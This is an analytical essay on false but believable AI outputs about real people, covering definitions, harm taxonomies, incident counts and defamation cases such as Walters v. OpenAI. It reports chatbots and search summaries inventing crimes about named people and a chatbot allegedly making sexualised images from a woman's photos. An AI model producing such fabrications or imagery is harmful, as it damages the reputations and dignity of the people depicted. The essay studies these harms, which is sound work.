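# False but believable AI outputs about real people: how to classify and weigh the harm

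## What counts as a false but believable output

Generative AI systems, which create text, images, audio and video on request, sometimes produce false content about real people and companies. In 2025 a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, filed a complaint against OpenAI over the answer its chatbot ChatGPT gave when he asked who he was. The answer falsely described him as in prison for murdering his children, alongside correct details of his life (Fortune, 2025). The same year, the Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google over an AI Overview, a machine-written summary shown with search results. The summary described a lawsuit by the state's attorney general that did not exist, and customers cancelled contracts, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The firm also discusses a January 2026 class action against xAI, in which a woman alleges that the company's chatbot Grok made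 sexualised images from photos she had posted.

People who study AI harms classify false but believable outputs about real people as hallucination, defamation, deepfake, misinformation or image-based abuse. In each case, an AI system produced something untrue about a real subject that looked real. It is less clear whether anyone has to be fooled for the subject to be harmed. A woman whose classmates share a fake nude of her may be harmed almost as much if they all know it is fake. Harm lists, laws and experiments differ on how to treat harm when no one is fooled, and on how it compares with the harm of leaking a true secret.

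### A working definition

No standard definition of this kind of content exists, and the nearest published ones each cover only part of it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses "AI-generated fake content" for text, pictures and sound, but keeps "deepfake" for audio or visual content that shows real people doing or saying things they never did. By those definitions, Holmen's invented conviction is fake content but not a deepfake. The EU's AI Act also leaves text out of its definition of "deep fake", which is an AI-generated or manipulated image, sound or video that resembles something existing and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply that test. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues,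 2026) separates the older terms, misinformation and disinformation, by whether the people who create and spread a falsehood know it is false, but a chatbot's mistake has no author who could know.

As a working definition, a *believable falsehood* is false content from an AI system about an identifiable person or organisation that a reasonable viewer with no other information could take as true or genuine.

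The content can be a sentence, a picture, a recording or a video. Proving that an AI system made it is often difficult. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues examined 112 fact checks from Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, that all raised the possibility of AI involvement, and the verdict was unequivocal in only 33. With voice clips, a skilled human impersonator often remained a possibility. Whether AI made the clip matters little to the person whose voice it imitates, but it matters a good deal to anyone trying to work out which company could have prevented it.

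A person can be identifiable without being named. Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024), in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, recount an American case in which a man said that the rapper Cardi B had put his back tattoo on a faceless model on her album cover. The court left it to the jury to decide whether he was "sufficiently identifiable". The working definition also covers organisations, because false content can lose them customers, as Wolf River Electric alleges. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, treats false content as a single mechanism of harm that exposes individuals to harassment and misrepresentation and damages the reputation and autonomy of organisations. EU law is broader than the working definition, because a deep fake need only show a person who could plausibly exist. The working definition excludes an advertisement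 with a convincing face that belongs to nobody, because there is no real person to harm.

"False" covers two things that the European Commission separates: authenticity, whether the content is what it purports to be, and truthfulness, whether what it conveys is correct. The two do not always go together. In January 2026 an AI image of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro being led from a plane went viral. He was in American custody, though in different clothes from those shown, and Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues class the image as only narrowly inaccurate. A fake nude hardly makes a statement at all, but it is false because it passes for a photograph that somebody took. Opinions are a borderline case. A chatbot's verdict that a journalist is sensationalist counts only so far as it implies some fact about what the journalist did.

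Much false content is not believable. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) compares misleading posts on separate scales for believability and harmfulness. Of the AI-generated posts, 76.83% had low believability and only about 6% had high believability. It is debatable how credulous a viewer to assume when judging whether content is believable. The Commission considers whoever will foreseeably see the content, including children and elderly people, rather than an average person. The maker's intentions don't matter, so a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower would not count as believable even if its maker meant it to deceive.

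The working definition differs on one point from the Commission, which also considers the setting in which content appears, so a fake in a place where nobody expects the truth may not count as a deep fake. The words "with no other information" exclude both the setting and any label from the test. Without them, a realistic fake nude with "AI" printed across it might be left out of the category before anyone asked whether it does harm.

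### Four invented cases

Four invented cases make the distinctions easier to follow, and they recur in later sections.

- A parent types a teacher's name into a chatbot. The answer gives her school and subject correctly and adds that a court convicted her of assaulting a pupil. No such trial took place.
- A classmate uploads a holiday photo of a twenty-year-old university student to an image app, orders a nude version and posts it in a group chat. The words "AI-generated" run across the picture.
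- A stranger asks a clinic's chatbot about an appointment and receives another patient's name and diagnosis, bipolar disorder. The diagnosis is correct.
- A satirical account posts an AI video in which a government minister, in his own voice, announces a tax on umbrellas. A caption marks it as parody.

The patient's case, included for comparison, is a *true leak*, the disclosure of accurate private information about an identifiable person without that person's consent. The other three cases are believable falsehoods that threaten different kinds of harm. The teacher faces *reputational harm*, a loss of standing and its consequences, such as lost work or friends. The student faces *dignitary harm*, meaning humiliation, violation or loss of control over her own image, regardless of what others believe.

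### Error and request

The parent wanted facts, so the teacher's conviction is the model's own error. In *AI Gossip*, Krueger and Osler (2025) trace such errors to the way chatbots work: they predict likely text, whether or not it is true, and the false claims appear alongside facts the reader already knows to be right. Their main example is Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter who published an unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Afterwards, when users asked about him, chatbots from other companies would list his job and career correctly and then add charges against his character, including that he had manipulated the Bing chatbot with flattery and threats. As far as Krueger and Osler know, no human commentator had accused him of that.

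Someone asked for the fake nude of the student and the fake video of the minister. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a taxonomy of AI harms drawn from 18 months of Reddit posts, includes posts from people who say they became targets of "revenge porn" after a widely used AI tool added a feature for removing clothes from photos.

A user who requests a fake knows it is fake. Bariach and colleagues argue that this knowledge often prevents harm until the image reaches other people, though they make an exception for some sexual images. When a model produces a falsehood by mistake, the user is the person most likely to believe it, and may be the only one who sees it, because chatbots give different answers to different users. The remedies also differ. A filter on requests can stop someone who asks for a nude of a classmate, but it can't protect a parent whose innocent question leads to a false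 output. In that case, Bariach and colleagues place responsibility with those who choose the training data and build the model.

### Four ways of admitting that it is fake

An *acknowledged fabrication* is a believable falsehood identified as fake by its maker, a label, the context or a later correction. Different audiences learn that it is fake at different times, so "everyone knew it was fake" is rarely quite accurate.

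A *label* is any notice, shown with the content, that the content is AI-generated, fictional or false. Because it appears with the content, it ought to be the most reliable of the four. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Act has required people who make deep fakes with AI for professional purposes to disclose this in a way that others can see or hear without special tools. The student's classmate is not acting professionally, so the duty would not apply to him. In practice, labels are often missing. When the Washington Post uploaded an AI video to eight large platforms, only YouTube added a warning, in the description where few would look, and all eight removed the digital marker that identified the clip as synthetic. The news site Indicator published 516 AI images and videos on five platforms and found correct labels on 169. Its March 2026 follow-up, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*,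 used more than 200 new items and again found inconsistent results. Some marks are invisible by design. Of the 36 cases in which Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues found a watermark or disclaimer, 13 had only a mark that Google's SynthID detection system could read, which helps fact-checkers but not people scrolling past.

Content needs no notice on it when its setting makes its nature evident. Followers of the satirical account know what it posts, so the minister's umbrella tax will not worry them. The Commission permits a lighter disclosure for works that are "evidently" satirical, artistic or fictional. It reads the word strictly, so the style, place of publication and audience's expectations should make the nature of the work plain, and ambiguous content does not qualify. But a clip loses its setting when people share it elsewhere. Somebody who receives the video in a family chat, cropped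 and without the account's name, sees a minister announcing a tax. The Commission does not hold makers responsible for that, because they need to consider only the audience they can reasonably foresee, given the channels they chose.

A maker's admission of using AI may appear on a profile page or in a reply, before the fake spreads or long after. In 11 of their 112 cases, Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues found that the account behind the content had admitted using AI. Most viewers, unlike fact-checkers, presumably do not look for such statements.

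Corrections come only after the harm is done, if they come at all. When ChatGPT made a false claim about Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, his solicitors sent OpenAI a concerns notice threatening defamation proceedings, and the output changed before any case began, according to the law firm O'Brien Solicitors. The change protected him from later readers, but people who had already seen the claim had no particular reason to ask again. James Keene, an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, alleges that complaining did not stop the false claims about him. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), his complaint states that AI Overviews went on producing falsehoods about him, including one about a life sentence, into late September 2026, long after he had told Google they were wrong. No court has yet ruled on this allegation. Both men had to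 start the process themselves, and Bariach and colleagues regard this as an injury in its own right, because a fake can force its subject to speak up and deny it.

### Truth and belief

Whether content is true and whether its audience is convinced are separate questions, and crossing them gives four situations.

| | Audience convinced | Audience not convinced |
|---|---|---|
| **Content false** | The parent believes in the teacher's conviction | The known fake: the group chat sees the student's labelled nude; followers watch the minister's parody |
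| **Content true** | The stranger believes the patient's diagnosis | The leak nobody believes: the stranger takes the diagnosis for a chatbot's mistake |

A case's place in the table depends on the viewer as much as on the content, so one video can be in two cells. The minister's parody moves to the left when someone in the family chat believes it. The teacher's conviction moves to the right if the parent has known her for years and does not believe it. Similarly, ChatGPT falsely linked Mark Walters, an American radio host, to embezzlement, but the one reader who saw the claim did not believe it. Walters sued OpenAI, and Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, thinks a claimant in England would also struggle on such facts.

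If harm to a person comes only through what others believe, the whole right-hand column is close to harmless, and a good label makes a serious fake trivial. If dignitary harm also counts, the student's picture remains serious however well the label works. The leak nobody believes is hard to assess under either view. The patient has lost control of a true secret, but nobody thinks differently of him yet, and one confirming remark from a relative could change that.

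### What the choice of category decides

A *harm taxonomy* is an ordered list of kinds of harm, used to classify incidents, design tests or set rules for AI systems. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) divide harms into tangible ones, such as injury and financial loss, and intangible ones, such as invasion of privacy and psychological harm. They warn that observers identify intangible harms less consistently. By their account, the teacher's lost salary is easier to record than the student's humiliation.

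An *incident database* is a public collection of reported cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Hoffmann and Frase sorted about 70 entries from one, the AI Incident Database, and argue that this kind of analysis can help developers test systems for a wider range of weaknesses. If a kind of harm has no category, it is hard to count, which makes it hard to argue that it deserves attention.

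A *severity rating* is a score or rank for how much weight a harm should get in a framework's priorities. Developers cannot test for everything or fix everything at once, so they may end up putting off a known problem indefinitely if it has a low rating.

The harm model that Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues applied to their 112 cases shows how these choices affect which outputs count as harmful. Under the model, a claim can cause harm if it is substantively false, enough people believe it to cause a given consequence, and those people could and would act on it. A fleeting emotion such as fear or anger does not count as harm. On these criteria, 66 of the 112 cases had little or no potential for harm, 24 of them because too few people believed the claim. This is a sensible filter for a fact-checker deciding which rumour to tackle first. But it would exclude the student's labelled nude, because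 too few people would believe the image was real, and a company that used the model to plan its safety tests would have no reason to test for such images. The sample would not have revealed this gap, because Full Fact selects claims of public interest and none of the 112 cases was a sexual fake.

The category also affects the choice of remedy. Bariach and colleagues distinguish images that harm by creating a false impression, such as a fake arrest of Donald Trump, from nude images, which can harm the person shown regardless of who looks at them. They recommend marking the fake arrest as synthetic. For harms that begin when the image is made, they argue that only the people who prepare the data, build the model or run the system can prevent them. Classifying the student's picture as misinformation therefore leads to recommending a label, which her picture already has.

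## Where existing AI harm lists and incident databases put these harms

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) tabulate 14 earlier taxonomies of AI harm and call the list incomplete. None of the schemes discussed below has a single category for believable falsehoods about real people. Depending on the scheme, the same output may count as misinformation, defamation, a privacy violation, fraud or psychological harm.

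The schemes borrow heavily from one another, so some old ones remain in use. Daniel Solove, an American law professor, published a taxonomy of privacy violations in 2006. *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to AI. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) presents a list compiled for Google DeepMind from published research. Li and colleagues based their own list partly on the 2023 and 2024 lists.

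The AI Incident Database currently sorts its incidents by a scheme from MIT's AI Risk Repository, which pools risks from many earlier sources. Software did the sorting, and the database's description of the scheme is marked provisional. Hoffmann and Frase's 2023 split between tangible and intangible harm has also been used to annotate the database. It lets an annotator assign several harms to one incident and change them later, according to *Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024), a taxonomy of harms from AI-generated speech.

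### True secrets and false accusations

A leak of true information, such as the patient's diagnosis, clearly belongs in category 2.1 of the MIT scheme, "Compromise of privacy by obtaining, leaking, or correctly inferring sensitive information". Weidinger and colleagues define privacy infringement in nearly the same words, as "Leaking, generating, or correctly inferring private and personal information about individuals".

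The word "correctly" matters in both definitions. If a chatbot wrongly guessed from someone's questions that he had bipolar disorder, the guess might harm him as much as a correct one, but it would fall outside category 2.1. The DeepMind wording might still cover it through the word "generating", since a model can generate private details that it has made up. The only example there is a leaked address and credit card number, which doesn't settle whether made-up details count.

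The teacher's case is harder to classify. The most obvious category for her invented conviction in the MIT scheme is 3.1, "False or misleading information", which covers systems that "inadvertently generate or spread incorrect or deceptive information". But that definition describes harm to users, who end up with false beliefs and may make bad decisions because of them. Here the user is the parent who asked about her. The teacher never used the chatbot, so the definition doesn't cover the harm to her. Anyone counting incidents under 3.1 would treat her invented conviction and a wrong museum opening time as the same kind of harm.

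Weidinger and colleagues have an entry for defamation, defined as "Facilitating slander, defamation, or false accusations", but they put it under malicious use, next to fraud and influence operations. Their example is real video footage with synthetic audio that attributes false statements to someone, and they mark the risk as anticipated rather than observed. Nobody was malicious in the teacher's case. Its content fits the defamation entry, but its cause fits "Propagating misconceptions/false beliefs", which again concerns what the audience comes to believe.

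Hutiri and colleagues borrowed the defamation wording but put it under its own heading, "Harm to reputation", and added that the accusation must damage the reputation of whoever it concerns. This seems the better arrangement, because the heading describes the teacher's loss rather than the motive of whoever caused it. Their scheme covers only synthetic speech, though, so it would exclude a typed answer.

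A "reputational" harm category can refer to someone other than the person a false output describes. AIAAIC, a public repository of AI, algorithmic and automation incidents, separates external impacts, such as those on individuals, from internal ones. According to Hutiri and colleagues, the internal group includes reputational damage along with operational, financial and legal trouble, so the reputation in question is presumably that of the organisation behind the system.

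### Solove's "distortion"

Distortion, a term in Solove's taxonomy, fits the teacher's case well. Lee and colleagues define it as "disseminating false or misleading information about people" and compare it to slander and libel. The definition covers only falsehoods about people, and it applies whether or not anyone meant harm. Treating a falsehood as a privacy violation may seem odd when nothing private has come out, but American law has a similar idea, false light.

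Lee and colleagues tested Solove's categories on real cases from AIAAIC, which held 1,049 cases in August 2023. They reviewed the 364 tagged as privacy issues and kept 310, discarding those without AI or without a privacy risk. They then checked a random tenth of the untagged cases and found 11 more, for a total of 321. Two people labelled a shared set of cases separately and agreed closely. Distortion appeared in 20 of the 321 incidents, exposure in 17, and disclosure (the improper sharing of people's data) in 45. One incident could have several labels.

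Their distortion cases all involve imitation. In one, people used a voice generator to make celebrities appear to utter racist remarks about an American congresswoman. In another, a film-maker used software to recreate the voice of the late Anthony Bourdain speaking lines. A chatbot's written falsehood also fits their definition, but it isn't among their examples. They excluded some incidents for involving inaccuracy but no privacy risk, so it is not obvious where inaccuracy about a person ends and distortion begins.

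Lee and colleagues merged Solove's separate category of appropriation, the use of someone's identity to serve another person's ends, into distortion. They did this because the two always occurred together in their incidents, although they accept that either could occur alone. The merger matters a good deal for content that everyone knows is fake. It removed the category that best described the student's picture, which is arguably a case of appropriation without distortion. Her classmate used her identity for his own purposes but labelled the picture as AI-generated, so he told no one anything false.

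### Whether a fake nude is a privacy harm

Lee and colleagues would classify the student's picture as exposure, along with deepfake pornography and apps that "undress" people in photographs. Solove defines exposure as revealing intimate things that society teaches people to conceal, but a fake nude reveals nothing intimate about her, because the body isn't hers. Bariach and colleagues cite legal theorists who argue that such an image still infringes the person's privacy by turning her identity into a fictitious sexual one. On that view, privacy includes control over one's sexual identity as well as over facts about oneself.

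The MIT scheme puts the picture elsewhere. It mentions "creating humiliating or sexual imagery" in category 4.3, "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", as an example of using AI to gain a personal advantage over others. That is an odd fit for the student's picture, because it's not clear what advantage her classmate gained. Category 1.2, on exposure to toxic content, mentions pornography, but there the person harmed is the viewer.

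Weidinger and colleagues' entry "Violation of personal integrity" fits best. They define it as "Non-consensual use of one's personal identity or likeness for unauthorised purposes", and their example is a deepfake made without the subject's consent. The definition doesn't require anyone to be fooled, so the labelled picture fits as well as an unlabelled one would.

*Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) helps to explain why people disagree about the privacy label. "Privacy" meant different things to the lawyers and the computer scientists at the workshop. Computer scientists often use mathematical definitions such as differential privacy, which guarantees that a system's output would be nearly the same whether or not any one person's record was in the data. Lawyers tend to ask which social norms apply in a setting and whether somebody broke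 them. Both groups generally knew about the difference and read each other's work with it in mind, but it was deep enough that the report's glossary deliberately leaves privacy undefined.

The two approaches give opposite answers about the student's picture. Under the mathematical test, there is no privacy problem, because the image app had no secret record of her to leak. Under the lawyers' test, the classmate who turned her holiday photo into a nude and posted it in a group chat broke a very clear norm. People who reject the privacy label may still think he did something terrible. But a company that uses only the mathematical definition could pass its privacy tests with an app that makes fake nudes of real people.

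### Parody

The MIT scheme has no natural place for the minister's captioned parody, since its disinformation category requires an intent to manipulate people and its fraud category requires a personal advantage. Leaving it out seems reasonable because the parody is a harmless joke.

But the definitions that work best for the student also apply to the minister. He did not consent to the use of his likeness either, so the video fits "Violation of personal integrity". Hutiri and colleagues define impersonation as pretending to be a specific person "for entertainment or fraud", which covers both the satirist and the swindler. They had criticised Weidinger and colleagues for tying impersonation to fraud. In four of the incidents they collected, software gave dead people a voice. They call this a violation of the right to self-determination, which does not seem to depend on whether the audience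 believes the voice is real, at least where the dead person was famous.

Bariach and colleagues also list humorous and satirical images as possible sources of reputational harm. One of their examples is a set of pictures of the actor Will Smith as Adolf Hitler in an invented Netflix series.

A scheme that doesn't require deception covers nude images labelled as fake, but it also covers a good deal of ordinary satire. Separating the two requires another criterion, such as whether the content is sexual or degrades the person shown.

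### The four cases side by side

The table classifies the four invented cases under each scheme, using the scheme's published wording. A few placements are judgement calls, and another reader could reasonably differ.

| Scheme | Teacher: false conviction | Student: labelled fake nude | Patient: true diagnosis leaked | Minister: captioned parody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT scheme, in the AI Incident Database | 3.1 False or misleading information | 4.3 Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation | 2.1 Compromise of privacy | None |
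| Hoffmann and Frase | Intangible; also tangible if she loses pay | Intangible | Intangible | None, unless he comes to some harm |
| Weidinger and colleagues | False beliefs, or defamation | Violation of personal integrity | Privacy infringement | Violation of personal integrity |
| Lee and colleagues | Distortion | Exposure | Disclosure | Distortion |
| Li and colleagues | Defamation; false beliefs | Sexualization; impersonation | Disclosure | Impersonation |
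| Bariach and colleagues (images only) | None | Sexual and reputational | None | Reputational, if extended to video |
| Hutiri and colleagues (speech only) | None; defamation if spoken | None | None; privacy attack if spoken | Impersonation |

The patient's case is a privacy harm in every scheme that covers typed text. Depending on the scheme, the student's picture counts as fraud, a violation of integrity, a privacy harm, a psychological harm or a sexual harm, and each label would send it to a different team inside a company. Hoffmann and Frase's split puts the student and the patient in the same category, since both suffer intangible harm.

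### What 499 incidents show

Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University counted how often such harms appear in public reports. They combined the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC and manually selected the 499 incidents in which a generative AI system was at fault. Two researchers recorded the type of output, who was harmed, what the harm was and what went wrong. They trained together on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately, and resolved every disagreement through discussion. They assigned each incident up to two harms from a list of 41, grouped into 12 categories.

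Reputational harm came up 80 times, but only 22 of those were defamation, libel or slander. The other 58 were "loss of confidence/trust". Reputational harm was the only category that tended to affect people who used or built the system rather than outsiders.

In their slides, *Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li and Bickersteth describe a Colorado lawyer who filed a motion citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They code the incident as harm to both reputation and civil liberties. The lawyer's reputation may well have suffered, but because of his own mistake, as ChatGPT had said nothing false about him.

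Defamation therefore accounts for about 4% of the incidents. This probably undercounts false accusations, because some fall under other categories. Impersonation and identity theft, which Li and colleagues treat as a harm to autonomy, came up 108 times. They note that some of those impersonations defamed the person imitated by making offensive remarks, and they cite a news story about pupils who made a racist deepfake of their school's principal. Some of these incidents may also be among the 22 counted as defamation, since an incident could have two harms.

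The limit of two harms per incident may hide others. When an incident involved more than two, the coders kept the two most severe, judging severity by the size of the group affected and how bad the harm could be. If a fake recording slanders a politician, imitates his voice and misleads voters, the slander could easily be left out because it affects one man, while the deception affects an electorate. The coders recorded political manipulation 95 times.

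Li and colleagues took their privacy labels, including distortion and exposure, from Lee and colleagues. They used distortion only twice and exposure three times, while Lee and colleagues used them 20 and 17 times in a smaller set. The samples differ, since Lee and colleagues looked only at privacy incidents and included every kind of AI, but the choice of categories probably explains much of the gap. In a list of only privacy risks, a fake nude has to go under exposure. Li and colleagues also had "Sexualization", under psychological harm, and used it 46 times.

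In this set, defamation and sexualization each came up more often than disclosure, which came up 10 times. These counts don't establish that false content about people harms more of them than leaks do. Li and colleagues warn that the press may over-report sensational incidents such as deepfake impersonations, and that companies have little reason to publish problems they find in their own testing. Where a report didn't say whether anyone came to harm, the coders assumed the worst case. People also can't tell journalists about leaks they never learn of.

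The AI Incident Database's automatic sorting is even less helpful. Of 988 classified incidents, 105 are in category 3.1 and 76 are in the whole area of privacy and security. Another 193 are in category 4.3, which counts fake nudes together with investment scams and plagiarism, so readers can't tell from the total how many people were shown in humiliating pictures.

### Tests and company frameworks

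The lists that developers test against sometimes cover these harms better than the lists researchers use to sort incidents. MLCommons, an industry consortium, released the chatbot benchmark AILuminate in December 2024. Its twelve hazard categories included separate ones for defamation and privacy, so a developer who ran it got some measure of how a model handled false accusations.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its generative AI profile, AI 600-1, in July 2024. It lists twelve risks, and harm to reputation isn't one of them. The false claim about the teacher's conviction would come under confabulation, NIST's term for false output that a system presents confidently. The fake picture of the student would come under obscene, degrading or abusive content, and the patient's false diagnosis under data privacy.

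Leading AI companies also publish frontier safety frameworks, in which they commit to extra safeguards once a model becomes dangerous enough. The versions that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025 cover risks such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and automated AI research, but not reputational harm to individuals. OpenAI defined "severe harm" as outcomes on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The frameworks were never meant to cover harm on the scale of one teacher losing a career. Companies handle false accusations and fake nudes through their usage policies and ordinary product testing.

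### No field for the label

None of the schemes in the table has a field for whether the content was labeled or its maker admitted it was fake. For each incident, the MIT scheme records the risk domain and subdomain, whether a human or an AI caused it, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after the system's release. Li and colleagues' four attributes don't cover labels either.

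Their closest category is a type of failure called "Undisclosed or unwelcome use", which they found in 80 incidents. It covers the use of generative AI where people expected human skill, work or creativity, as when students cheat or a publisher replaces an illustrator. Because it includes both hidden use and use that is only unwelcome, an openly labelled AI image and an undisclosed one can receive the same code.

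Two of the schemes discuss labels but don't record them. Weidinger and colleagues treat clear signposting as part of the context that determines whether false output misleads anyone, and they want developers to test this with real users. Bariach and colleagues advise marking misleading images as synthetic.

Li and colleagues recommend tracking where content came from and detecting synthetic material, but they also cite Michelle Ding and Harini Suresh, who argue that being detectable does not make a fake intimate image harmless. How often such cases arise can't be determined from Li and colleagues' data. Counting the acknowledged fabrications among the 499 incidents would require reading the original reports one at a time.

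## Defamation law: harm that depends on being believed

Defamation law protects reputation against false statements, written (libel) or spoken (slander), and people who sue AI companies over invented statements mostly rely on it. A defamation claim may depend on whether a reasonable reader would have taken the statement as fact, so a judge, unlike someone compiling a harm list or incident database, can't ignore whether the statement carried a label.

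### What a claimant must prove

Each American state has its own defamation law, within limits the Supreme Court has set under the First Amendment. The wording varies, but Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026) lists the usual elements. The claimant must show that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about the claimant to a third party, with the required degree of fault, and that this harmed the claimant's reputation.

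Lawyers call the communication "publication", but one reader is enough, so a private chat session can qualify.

Truth is a complete defence to defamation, however cruel the motive and however great the loss. The usual reasoning is that people have no right to a good name that depends on others not knowing the facts. The clinic patient whose diagnosis leaked therefore has no defamation claim, even if he loses his job over it. In the AI cases, the two sides rarely dispute that the output was false.

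The degree of fault a claimant must prove depends on who the claimant is. A private person usually has to show negligence, meaning that the defendant took less care than a reasonable publisher would have. A public figure has to show *actual malice*, which the Supreme Court defined in New York Times v. Sullivan (1964) as publishing a statement while knowing that it was false, or with reckless disregard for whether it was. The term does not refer to spite. In that case, an Alabama jury had awarded a city commissioner $500,000 over a civil rights advertisement that contained several errors. The justices feared that critics of officials would keep quiet if an honest mistake could ruin them. A public figure must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the people responsible for the publication, not just the company, acted with actual malice. That is difficult when nobody at the company wrote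 or read the sentence before it appeared on a user's screen.

Many states presume damage when a statement accuses someone of a crime, a rule lawyers call defamation per se. But if the statement is about a matter of public concern, even a private claimant must prove actual malice to benefit from the presumption.

English law is easier on the claimant in some ways, since the defendant has to prove truth and there is no actual malice rule, but it is stricter about harm. Under the Defamation Act 2013, a statement is not defamatory unless its publication has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. For a business, that means serious financial loss. In Lachaux v Independent Print (2019), the UK Supreme Court held that the claimant must prove serious harm as a fact, based on the statement's actual impact on its readers as well as its words. Even a terrible accusation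 would probably fail this test if its only reader was sceptical.

### How the injury is supposed to happen

Defamation law assumes that a false statement injures its subject through other people's beliefs. Someone reads the statement, takes it as fact, thinks worse of the subject and perhaps hires somebody else. If no reader could take the statement as fact, this injury cannot occur. American courts therefore ask whether people could reasonably understand the statement, in context, as describing actual facts about the claimant or actual events the claimant took part in. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) links this test, as Georgia courts apply it, to *Pring v. Penthouse*, a 1982 federal appeals court decision about a magazine's sexual fantasy featuring a Miss Wyoming.

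Some courts also ask whether actual readers believed the statement. In Georgia, for example, a claim can fail because nobody did. In Delaware, a reasonable reader must be able to take the statement as fact, but the claimant does not have to produce anyone who did.

Hustler Magazine v. Falwell (1988) tested the theory on a parody that plainly hurt its subject. In 1983 the pornographic magazine Hustler printed a mock advertisement in which Jerry Falwell, a Baptist minister and conservative campaigner, recalled a drunken first sexual experience with his mother in an outhouse. Small print at the bottom of the page labeled it a parody, not to be taken seriously. Falwell sued for libel and for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The jury rejected the libel claim because nobody could reasonably understand the advertisement as describing actual facts about him, but it accepted the distress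 claim and awarded him $200,000.

The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award. It held that a public figure who sues over distress instead of defamation must still prove a false statement of fact made with actual malice, even if the distress is real. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that a test based on outrageousness would let jurors punish speech because they disliked it, and he pointed to the long tradition of savage political cartoons.

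The decision is about public figures and was partly meant to protect political satire. It doesn't settle the case of a student whose classmates share a fake nude of them that is labelled as fake.

### Walters v. OpenAI

The lawsuit by the radio host Mark Walters is the best-documented AI defamation case to reach a final decision in a trial court. On 3 May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist and a friend of Walters for more than a decade, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation, had just filed against Washington state's attorney general. He first pasted parts of the complaint and got an accurate summary. Then he opened a new session and pasted only a link. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read documents. When he entered the link again, it summarized a non-existent lawsuit accusing the foundation's treasurer of embezzlement.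 When he pressed further, ChatGPT named Walters as the treasurer.

Riehl found nothing online to support this, and the case number ChatGPT gave belonged to an unrelated case. He called the head of the foundation, who told him the story was made up. All this took about an hour and a half.

Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on 19 May 2025. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), lists three grounds for the ruling, each enough to end the case.

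The first ground was that the answer had no defamatory meaning, in large part because of disclaimers. Riehl had twice accepted terms of use that warned of incorrect output about real people, and a line below the text box repeated that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Cason also relied on facts specific to that conversation. Riehl had received replies stating that ChatGPT could not open the link and that its knowledge ended before the lawsuit was filed, and he had the real complaint to check against. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog that quotes the order at length, the ruling describes what "a reasonable user like Riehl" would have thought, and he knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce fiction.

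Cason separately held that the output did not communicate a defamatory meaning because Riehl did not believe it. The evidence of his disbelief was more mixed than the ruling implies. Riehl testified that he knew at once that the answer did not match the document he had asked about. But *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025) quotes him calling the statements "very convincing" and testifying that "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that he had at one stage suspected that ChatGPT was describing another lawsuit, drawn from files that were not public. For part of those ninety minutes, a friend of Walters seems to have half believed that he was a thief. A rule that sorts readers into believers and disbelievers does not clearly cover partial belief.

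The second ground was fault. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he did not rebut the company's expert, who testified that OpenAI had gone to great lengths to reduce such errors. He argued that it was negligent to release a product known to invent things. Cason replied that this would make developers liable for every mistake, however careful they were, which is strict liability, not negligence. She also found that Walters was a public figure on gun rights and that nobody at OpenAI had acted with actual malice.

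The third ground was damage. Walters admitted in his deposition that the answer had not harmed him, which rebutted the presumption of harm that normally follows from a false accusation of crime. He could not claim punitive damages either, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction. He and Riehl both re-entered the same prompts the day after the first conversation, and the accusation did not come up again.

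A claimant would have a much better case if a reader had believed the story and a customer had left because of it. The law firm Haynes Boone points out that Walters is one trial court's view on unusual facts. The ruling does not settle what would happen if many people received the output, or if the company had already received a complaint about it.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and film-maker, raised some of those questions when he sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 statements that he attributes to its AI tools. They include accusations of sexual assault and of raping a minor, and claims that he had been convicted of assault and had admitted shooting a man in the leg. His *Complaint* alleges that the tools supported these claims with links to articles that did not exist, sometimes under the names of real journalists.

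Claims Journal described the case as being about Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, but the 22 statements all date from August to October 2025, after Google had merged Bard into Gemini. Starbuck uses the older Bard statements mainly as evidence that Google knew about the problem.

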